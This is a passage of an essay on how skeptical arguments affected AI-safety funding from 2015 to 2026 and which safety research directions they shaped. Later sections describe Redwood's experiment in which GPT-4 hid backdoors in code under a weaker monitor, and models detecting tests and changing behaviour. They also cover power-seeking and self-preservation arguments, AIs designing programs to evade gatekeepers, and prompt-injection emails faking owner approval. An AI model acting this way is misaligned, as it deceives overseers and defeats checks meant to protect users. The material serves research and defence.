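Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave the fullest reply. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had been a skeptic. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he listed the importance of AI risk among the topics on which his views had changed "fairly dramatically".

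In May 2016, Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) quoted Ng and accepted that certain forms of advanced AI might well be hundreds or thousands of years away. But he had found no systematic argument for that view, and he thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative AI," meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

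That definition avoids most of the philosophical critiques. A transformative system doesn't have to be conscious or think like a person, and it can lack many human abilities. A machine that can't prove its own Gödel sentence, or that doesn't understand words in Bender and Koller's sense, might still do most of the work of a scientist.

Karnofsky admitted that his evidence for the 10 percent estimate was thin. One survey of AI researchers implied a 10 percent chance of human-level machines by 2024 or 2034, depending on how one averaged the answers, but he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were also his friends, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. On the evidence of 2026, 10 percent looks too low, although asking enthusiastic friends could easily have produced a number much too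 high.

Karnofsky wrote that without this belief, AI risk would probably still have been one of the organization's causes, but not such a high priority. He had earlier argued against funding work on AI risk when the case for it rested on a tiny chance of an enormous harm, but that objection didn't apply to a 10 percent chance.

He left Ng's other point, that nobody knew how to do useful work yet, for a later post. Ng was partly right. Alexander Berger, the organization's current head, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early grants felt "highly speculative", and that the field lacked talented people and a clear strategy. He adds that by early 2025 more capable AI systems had made safety experiments easier. But early grants could help train people even when they couldn't produce many results. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project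 that became MATS, a training program for safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and more than 80 percent of alumni now reportedly work on AI safety and security full-time.

### What the funder took from AI's history

People also told Karnofsky to discount the researchers' forecasts because the field had raised false alarms before. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser checked this against the original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016) and found one real period of overconfidence about human-level machines, from 1956 to about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems that companies could sell.

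Even in the first period, predictions were less extreme than their reputation. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away, but Minsky denied saying this, and the article is full of other errors. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought they would take more than 50, and they turned out to be right.

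One bad period is little evidence that AI forecasts are always too optimistic. Karnofsky likewise thought the false alarms gave little additional reason to discount researchers' forecasts, though he conceded that his organization might well have believed the forecasts made in the 1960s. Later work by the same funder suggests that history is a poor guide in either direction. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reported that old long-range forecasts were often too vague for anyone to judge whether they had come true.

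Muehlhauser also asked which early critics he would have believed at the time. He rejected the librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 argument that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence, because Taube never explained why the same limit would not apply to human brains. He was much more impressed by Dreyfus, whose criticisms of 1960s AI he judged largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

Muehlhauser, a researcher at the main funder of AI safety, sided with Dreyfus, the best-known critic of early AI. The organization still funded safety work, which was consistent with Muehlhauser's view because he took Dreyfus to be criticizing only digital computers running handwritten rules. If that is right, Dreyfus's success in the 1960s is no reason to doubt neural networks. The reading is generous, since Dreyfus had also written that everyday language needed an entirely different sort of computer.

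*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues from the opposite side that Open Philanthropy was still too skeptical. It says the funder had badly mistaken views about when powerful AI would arrive, and that these views determined how it spent its money. Berger's letter partly supports this. He writes that people who expected AGI soon have made far more accurate predictions than he has, and that for several years in a row he half expected progress to slow down. Skepticism therefore probably held back some funding before 2025, but it was a private expectation of slower progress and does not seem to have rested on a theorem or philosophical argument.

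### The August 2025 episode

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model felt like a PhD-level expert in every subject. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but bugs and a confused launch disappointed many users. That weekend David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it was now "effectively proven wrong", according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete.

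Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, lists Sacks's four reasons: several companies had models of similar ability, so none was far ahead; open models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost; startups would build specialized products on general models; and people still had to prompt the models and check their work. Only the last reason concerns what AI cannot do, and it described the models of 2025. The other three are mostly about who will control AI, but any of several competing companies could still build something dangerous.

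The mood in Silicon Valley changed at about the same time. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reports that Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Ng called AGI overhyped. Max Tegmark, who runs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, suspected that the companies were changing their language to avoid regulation while continuing to build the same systems.

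Most of the American policies that fit Sacks's view came before his statement. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Officials defended their approach mainly as a way to compete with China and spare companies from heavy regulation, and neither reason depends on doubting that AGI is possible.

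In December 2025 Trump tried again to restrain the states, this time with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge their AI laws. Disappointment over GPT-5 may have made the order easier to defend, but the administration had wanted the policy before GPT-5 was released.

Other changes went against Sacks. In September 2025, less than two months after GPT-5, California adopted SB 53, the first major American law on AI safety. The law shows that Sacks had not made safety legislation politically impossible, at least in California, but it is a poor measure of how many people he persuaded, because its supporters had started work long before August. The safety advocates quoted in Obsolete were more worried about Washington, where they thought officials were overreacting to one disappointing product.

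The episode therefore looks more like an extra argument for an existing policy than the cause of a new one. American officials could have used the Lighthill report in much the same way in 1973.

### Philanthropic money before and after

Private funders showed no sign of pulling back. In September 2025, Coefficient recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, according to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. In November it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. The Redwood grant is better evidence because it came three months after GPT-5's release, while the decision on FAR.AI may have been nearly complete before then.

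The yearly totals suggest the same thing, but they combine different things. The most convenient list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), maintained by Manifund, a small grantmaking platform. It lists $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), it lists $35 million and $64 million for the same years. The table compares these with narrower and earlier figures.

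| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient: technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (plan) |
| Coefficient: Manifund's wider count | – | $409 million | $1 billion (plan) |
| SFF: all causes | $41 million | $35 million | $64 million (recommended or expected) |
| SFF: AI only | – | About $29 million | – |

Manifund's figure of $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The figure in the first row, from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), excludes biosecurity and is the better measure of safety work. By either figure, Coefficient is by far the largest funder on the list.

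The billion dollars planned for 2026 is in commitments, some of which will pay for several years of work. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Outsiders can't yet check most of this. By November 2026 the public list for Coefficient's AI fund showed grants worth $241 million for the year. Manifund names three grants missing from the list: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organization), the Redwood grant, and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into safety research. Together with the listed grants, these total about $480 million, so roughly half of the planned billion can't be matched to any of these grants.

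The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gets its money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the year's total at $34.3 million, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had estimated. But nearly $10 million of this was matching pledges, which recipients could collect only if other donors gave too. The fund also supports biosecurity, longevity and other causes, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorted the recipients by hand, estimates that about 86 percent of the money went to AI.

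Manifund reports that the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.1 million for 2026, far more than the $20 million to $40 million the fund had predicted for all its rounds that year. Tallinn's share is $34.1 million, almost exactly what he gave in 2025. The increase comes from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, who contributes $29 million. His fortune also supplies most of Coefficient's money, so the growth in these two rows is largely one family's decision.

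These totals can't rule out that safety funding would have grown even faster without the disappointment over GPT-5. Part of the growth in 2025 also came from a call for proposals on technical safety research that Coefficient issued at the start of the year, which helped raise its grants for such work from $46 million to $157 million. But nothing in Berger's letter suggests that the disappointment in August mattered much. He writes that there was "maybe a lull in mid-2025" and that progress then sped up again. In March 2026 he warned that AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their limited time creating new organizations.

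One safety fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, did shrink. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but recorded only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. A reader could easily have attributed the decline to GPT-5 from the dates alone.

### Institutes, companies and careers

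Governments are more exposed to skeptical advisers than private donors are, because an adviser such as Sacks can reach the people who set budgets. No famous cut to the institutes' budgets followed August 2025, but that doesn't show the budgets were untouched. The clearest known difficulty is keeping staff, which Berger said had been hard for the government institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Competition from AI companies is a more likely reason than doubts about AI.

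Some government programs have continued. DARPA and the NSF, working with CAISI, now run AI Forge, which pays American universities to study how to interpret and control AI systems and make them robust. Awards in its second cycle are about $1.5 million for one year. The White House's *AI Action Plan* had recommended almost exactly this kind of program in July 2025, and the administration went ahead with it after Sacks's statement. In Britain, the AI Security Institute leads a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research. Governments can evidently pay for such work without accepting that AGI is near, because an unreliable AI system is also a problem for an army or a hospital.

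Safety teams inside AI companies answer to managers who mostly expect AI to become extremely powerful, so arguments that it can't are unlikely to affect their budgets. A fall in sales or a new race with a competitor would threaten those budgets more. The companies' joint support for outside research is small and seems to be ending, also for reasons unrelated to skepticism. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for 11 projects. According to Manifund, the AI Safety Fund has announced no new recipients in 2026 and appears to be winding down after distributing most of its original $10 million or so.

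The effect on careers is the hardest to measure. After the GPT-5 release, Obsolete interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier, but all of them seem to have remained committed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that many people should be working on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away.

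These were prominent people who had already chosen the field. A student who read in August 2025 that AGI was a distraction, and took a different job, would not be among them. For the same reason, it is hard to know how many students *Perceptrons* turned away from neural networks. Plenty of people still seem to want to enter AI safety. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, began making grants on a large scale in 2026 and had made more than 1,200 by November, mostly small.

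Ng's remark in 2015 may have had more influence on careers than anything said in 2025. AI safety was a tiny field then, and a student who asked a machine-learning professor about AI risk would probably have heard something similar. Nobody seems to have counted how many students stayed out of the field because of such remarks.

### One dominant funder

AI safety research now depends on Coefficient about as much as AI laboratories depended on ARPA in the 1960s. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and will provide about 54 percent in 2026. The 2026 share would be 71 percent without two uncertain entries. One is $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and has not yet published a list of its safety grants. The other is a $200 million target from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors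 and has since taken down the page that gave the target.

Funding with several named sources may still come mostly from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters, but Coefficient's $28.7 million accounts for nearly all of the money.

Funding decisions are also concentrated, so a critic who wanted to stop the money would need to persuade only a handful of people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice from Coefficient's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. ARPA's computing office worked in much the same way in the 1960s under Licklider,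 whom Berger quotes with admiration in his letter.

AI safety funders hold very different beliefs from the officials of the 1960s and 1970s. ARPA paid for AI because it expected useful machines, so each disappointing program weakened the case for the next grant. The SRC asked Lighthill whether AI was a better use of scarce science money than other subjects. A safety funder only has to believe that dangerous AI is reasonably likely. Berger told Smith that the original case was "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

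A disappointing model does little to weaken the case for funding AI safety research. Suppose a funder puts the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent, and a year of poor results lowers it to 8 percent. The expected value of preparing for it falls by a fifth, which would hardly justify closing a program. A delay can also make a grant more useful, because researchers have longer to finish the work. Only an argument that convinced the funder that transformative AI was impossible, or many decades away, would remove the reason to give.

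The recent growth is less secure than the basic commitment. Coefficient gives shorter timelines as one of its two main reasons for moving so fast, though it thinks most of its work would be worthwhile even if AI took much longer. If progress stalled for several years, Coefficient might well return to the slower pace of 2024. It could also change course for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects, as Congress did when it passed the Mansfield Amendment. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* acknowledges that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and groups. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its support from one researcher over public statements it found objectionable.

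New donors may soon make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and Berger calculates that this could lead to about $40 billion a year in giving across all causes. But much of this wealth would be shares in AI companies, so unlike ARPA's budget, it would depend on AI's success. If investors became convinced that language models had reached their limit, these donors would lose much of their money just as the case for safety research looked weakest.

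## How skeptical arguments affect what safety researchers study

Skeptical arguments can change what safety researchers study even when they don't stop the funding. If language models are a dead end, as LeCun argues, methods for making them safe may not work on whatever replaces them. Some researchers have responded by designing a different kind of system. Others have studied theorems about the limits of what can be checked about a program. These theorems are in-principle critiques of safety research itself.

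### Will research on language models carry over?

Some safety methods depend on how language models work. Developers can look for signs of bad intentions in a reasoning model's chain of thought, for example, because the model writes it in ordinary language. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* points out that this monitoring would fail on a system that doesn't use natural language.

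Other methods would transfer more easily. A test of whether a system will help someone make a weapon measures only behavior, so researchers could run it on almost any design. The results might be harder to interpret, though, because a test that predicts flattery in language models may predict nothing about a system that learned in another way.

The usual reply is that current models are the best evidence anyone has, because they are the most capable general systems in existence and already do some things that safety researchers once discussed only in theory, such as deceiving people. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* adds that language models still improve as developers make them larger. It also argues that a replacement might reach its full capability quickly, because developers spent most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up,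 and the computing power now exists.

That last argument supports urgency more than research on language models. If a new design could quickly overtake language models, safety researchers would have little time to redo their work, and it would matter more which of their methods carried over to the new design.

Redwood Research has continued to study language models. In experiments it published in 2023, researchers told GPT-4 to hide backdoors in some of the programs it wrote, then used GPT-3.5, a weaker model they trusted, to review the programs. The method doesn't require looking inside the stronger model, so it might also work on a system with a different design, provided the weaker model can still interpret what that system writes.

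Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to replace the way companies train AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that training a system to imitate people, then rewarding it for answers users approve of, can give it goals that nobody intended.

### Two designs that start from the faults of current systems

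Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, both want safety to come from a system's basic design, but only LeCun's proposal starts from doubts about what language models can do. LeCun thinks current systems are too limited. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, he said almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which might make them dangerous. Bengio worries instead about how fast current systems are improving. He told Fortune (2026) that their ability to act on their own had progressed "in an exponential way".

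In the design LeCun calls objective-driven, the system uses its world model's predictions to find the actions that best meet its objectives. Some objectives describe the task, and others are guardrails that people build in. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) says such systems should be safe "By design, not by fine-tuning", meaning without relying on extra training to correct a finished model. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares this to the careful engineering and regulation that make airplanes safe.

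Suppose a delivery robot scores each route by adding its length in seconds to 100 times the predicted chance of hitting someone, then takes the route with the lowest score. A shortcut that takes 10 seconds with a 20 percent chance of a collision scores 30, and a detour that takes 18 seconds with no risk scores 18, so the robot takes the detour. A cleverly worded request can't change this, because the collision penalty is part of the calculation. But if the world model wrongly predicts a 2 percent chance of a collision, the shortcut scores 12 and the robot takes it. A system that compares thousands of routes is especially likely to pick one whose danger it underestimates.

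The main objection is that any capable enough system that pursues goals will tend to seek power and try to stay switched on, because both help with almost any goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why its authors want a system without goals. LeCun's guardrails would have to exclude every harmful way of reaching an objective, and nobody knows how to list them all for a system that can do almost anything.

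LeCun's design seems to have no published safety case as detailed as the one for Bengio's. VKTR reports that LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is aiming at uses where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", including robots and industrial control. These are good places to start because engineers can define a collision or an overheated tank much more precisely than harm in general.

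Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, first appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Before training, the developers label most text as a record of what someone said, so the predictor learns that a person made a claim and has to work out separately whether the claim is true. This should let it explain human goals and biases without adopting them. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it has no incentive to influence them.

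The predictor also serves as a guardrail. Suppose it estimates a 0.1 percent chance of some serious harm if the system stays silent and 1 percent if the system answers. Answering would multiply the odds of harm by about ten. If that factor exceeds a limit the designers have set, the system withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause serious harm, and nothing in training pushes it to. If a disaster required 50 wrong answers, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the disaster would happen by accident once in 10⁵⁰ tries. But errors in a real network are often related, because one learned feature can affect thousands of answers. The proof therefore depends heavily on its assumptions about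 training and about how rare dangerous predictors are.

According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter because the leading systems are advancing so fast. The doubt about practice is reasonable, because Bengio and colleagues set out what the labeling of text must achieve but give no finished method for doing it.

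The design's scope is also changing. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Bengio summarized the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". He now believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero said in July that it was working on agents, but that the published argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or agents built on the predictor.

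An agent of this kind would be much like LeCun's, since both would choose actions by predicting their consequences. The remaining difference would be in training, where Bengio wants to keep the predictive part from acquiring goals about what happens.

### Theorems about what nobody can verify

LawZero tries to prove something about one carefully designed system. Several theorems show that nobody can do the same for every system. The most general is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. As *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes, anyone can check whether a program's description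 has at most 100 states.

The proof uses the same theorem by Turing that Penrose relied on. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever leak a password. For any computation, we could write a program that runs it silently and leaks the password if and only if the computation finishes. The checker could then determine whether any given computation finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

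*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example program only a few lines long. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every practical test, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

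*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI. The paper assumes that a program, the judge, can already decide whether any given output is acceptable. Even then, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will satisfy the judge on every input. If one existed, someone could build an AI that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

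Melo and colleagues stress the word "arbitrary", because developers can choose to build systems that are easy to check. One of their examples is a network that looks at a picture and reports its confidence that the picture shows a cat, which should be a number from 0 to 1. The network alone might return 1.7 or −3. One extra step prevents this:

answer = min(1, max(0, x)),

where x is the network's number. The larger of x and 0 is never below 0, and the smaller of that result and 1 is never above 1. The proof works for every x, so nobody has to understand the network. It does require the network to finish, but an ordinary network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations.

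The same method works with any judge. If the judge rejects an output, the program returns a default answer that the judge accepts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing the judge, since "harmless" is much harder to define than "between 0 and 1". Agents add another problem because they run a model in a loop that may never end, so Melo and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on the number of steps.

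Pérez-Acle compares what a gatekeeper can check with and without such a time limit. With a limit, the gatekeeper can always find out whether a program opens the safe by running it in a sealed environment for the whole period, but any checker that is always right must take about that long on some programs. Without a limit, the gatekeeper can still confirm every violation by watching for it, but no set of checkable rules can certify every program that never opens the safe.

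A cautious gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing every program it can't certify, which blocks some safe programs but lets no dangerous ones through. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are mostly deliberately designed. This is less reassuring if a capable AI could design such programs to get past the gatekeeper, but a cautious gatekeeper would refuse those too.

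*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites limits like these to argue that alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend, is not solvable in general. It also accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, which the theorems allow. Like the perceptron theorems, they are correct, but they rule out only a checker that works on every program, and a developer needs one that works on a single system. Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether anyone can make a very powerful AI that is also easy to check, which is an engineering question.

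### How Löb's theorem opened a line of research

A related theorem, published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955, has led researchers to new problems rather than discouraging them. To show that its own proofs of a statement P are reliable, a formal system such as Peano arithmetic would have to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". Löb showed that it can do so only when it can already prove P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

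This creates a difficulty for an AI building a smarter successor. Suppose the AI takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and the successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the AI must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it can already prove safe itself. It would have to work out the successor's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would have weaker axioms than the last.

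Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned this into a research problem in 2013. They called agents that approve of successors like themselves "tiling" agents, after a pattern that repeats across a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online post announcing their paper, Yudkowsky explained that testing might not be enough because even a 1 percent chance of disaster at each change adds up to about an even chance after 70 changes. A proof doesn't carry a separate risk at each step if its axioms are true.

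One commenter objected that there were so many possible kinds of AI, perhaps 10 billion, that work on any one model would almost certainly be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that even a wrong formal model is useful, because researchers can then say exactly what it fails to do. The objection looks strong today, since the leading systems are trained networks that don't act by proving theorems. But when an AI should trust its successor has become a more practical question, now that AI agents propose changes to their own code.

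Progress has been slow. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggested letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Embedded Agency* (2019) noted that the results applied only to limited kinds of agents, such as those that settle for any good enough outcome.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to prove some simple results about agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. Under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper calls that result unsatisfying because one of the conditions comes close to assuming that the agent already considers its own decisions good. It also says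 the theorems are still far from providing much practical advice.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) also describes a surprising positive use of Löb's theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. FairBot is a program that reads the other player's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either will find a proof.

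Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. Their proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves P, and both programs cooperate. The result still holds if the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. AI agents that can inspect one another's code might someday use something similar to make deals.

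### Checking what a test measures

The most useful habit safety researchers can take from skeptics is to ask what a good score shows. Marcus has long argued that networks can do well on familiar examples without learning the underlying rule. A safety test can mislead in the same way. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect a test and change their behavior, so a good result may show only how a model behaves under observation.

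*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that, for AI systems that update themselves, no automatic check can approve every real improvement and nothing else. A check can work perfectly if it only has to measure performance within fixed limits, but the paper constructs a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. An hour-long test, for instance, would approve an update that makes a program slightly better in the first hour and much worse afterward.

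Filters against prompt injection are a practical example. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, and developers use classifiers to detect them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who tried classifiers on attacks that manipulate the context of a request and found that the classifiers did little better than chance. For example, an email might falsely state that the agent's owner has already approved a payment, without containing anything that looks like a hidden command. A developer who tested a filter only on obvious commands could wrongly believe that the agent was protected. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that stricter fixed rules would block legitimate requests, so better tests will not be enough to fix the defense.
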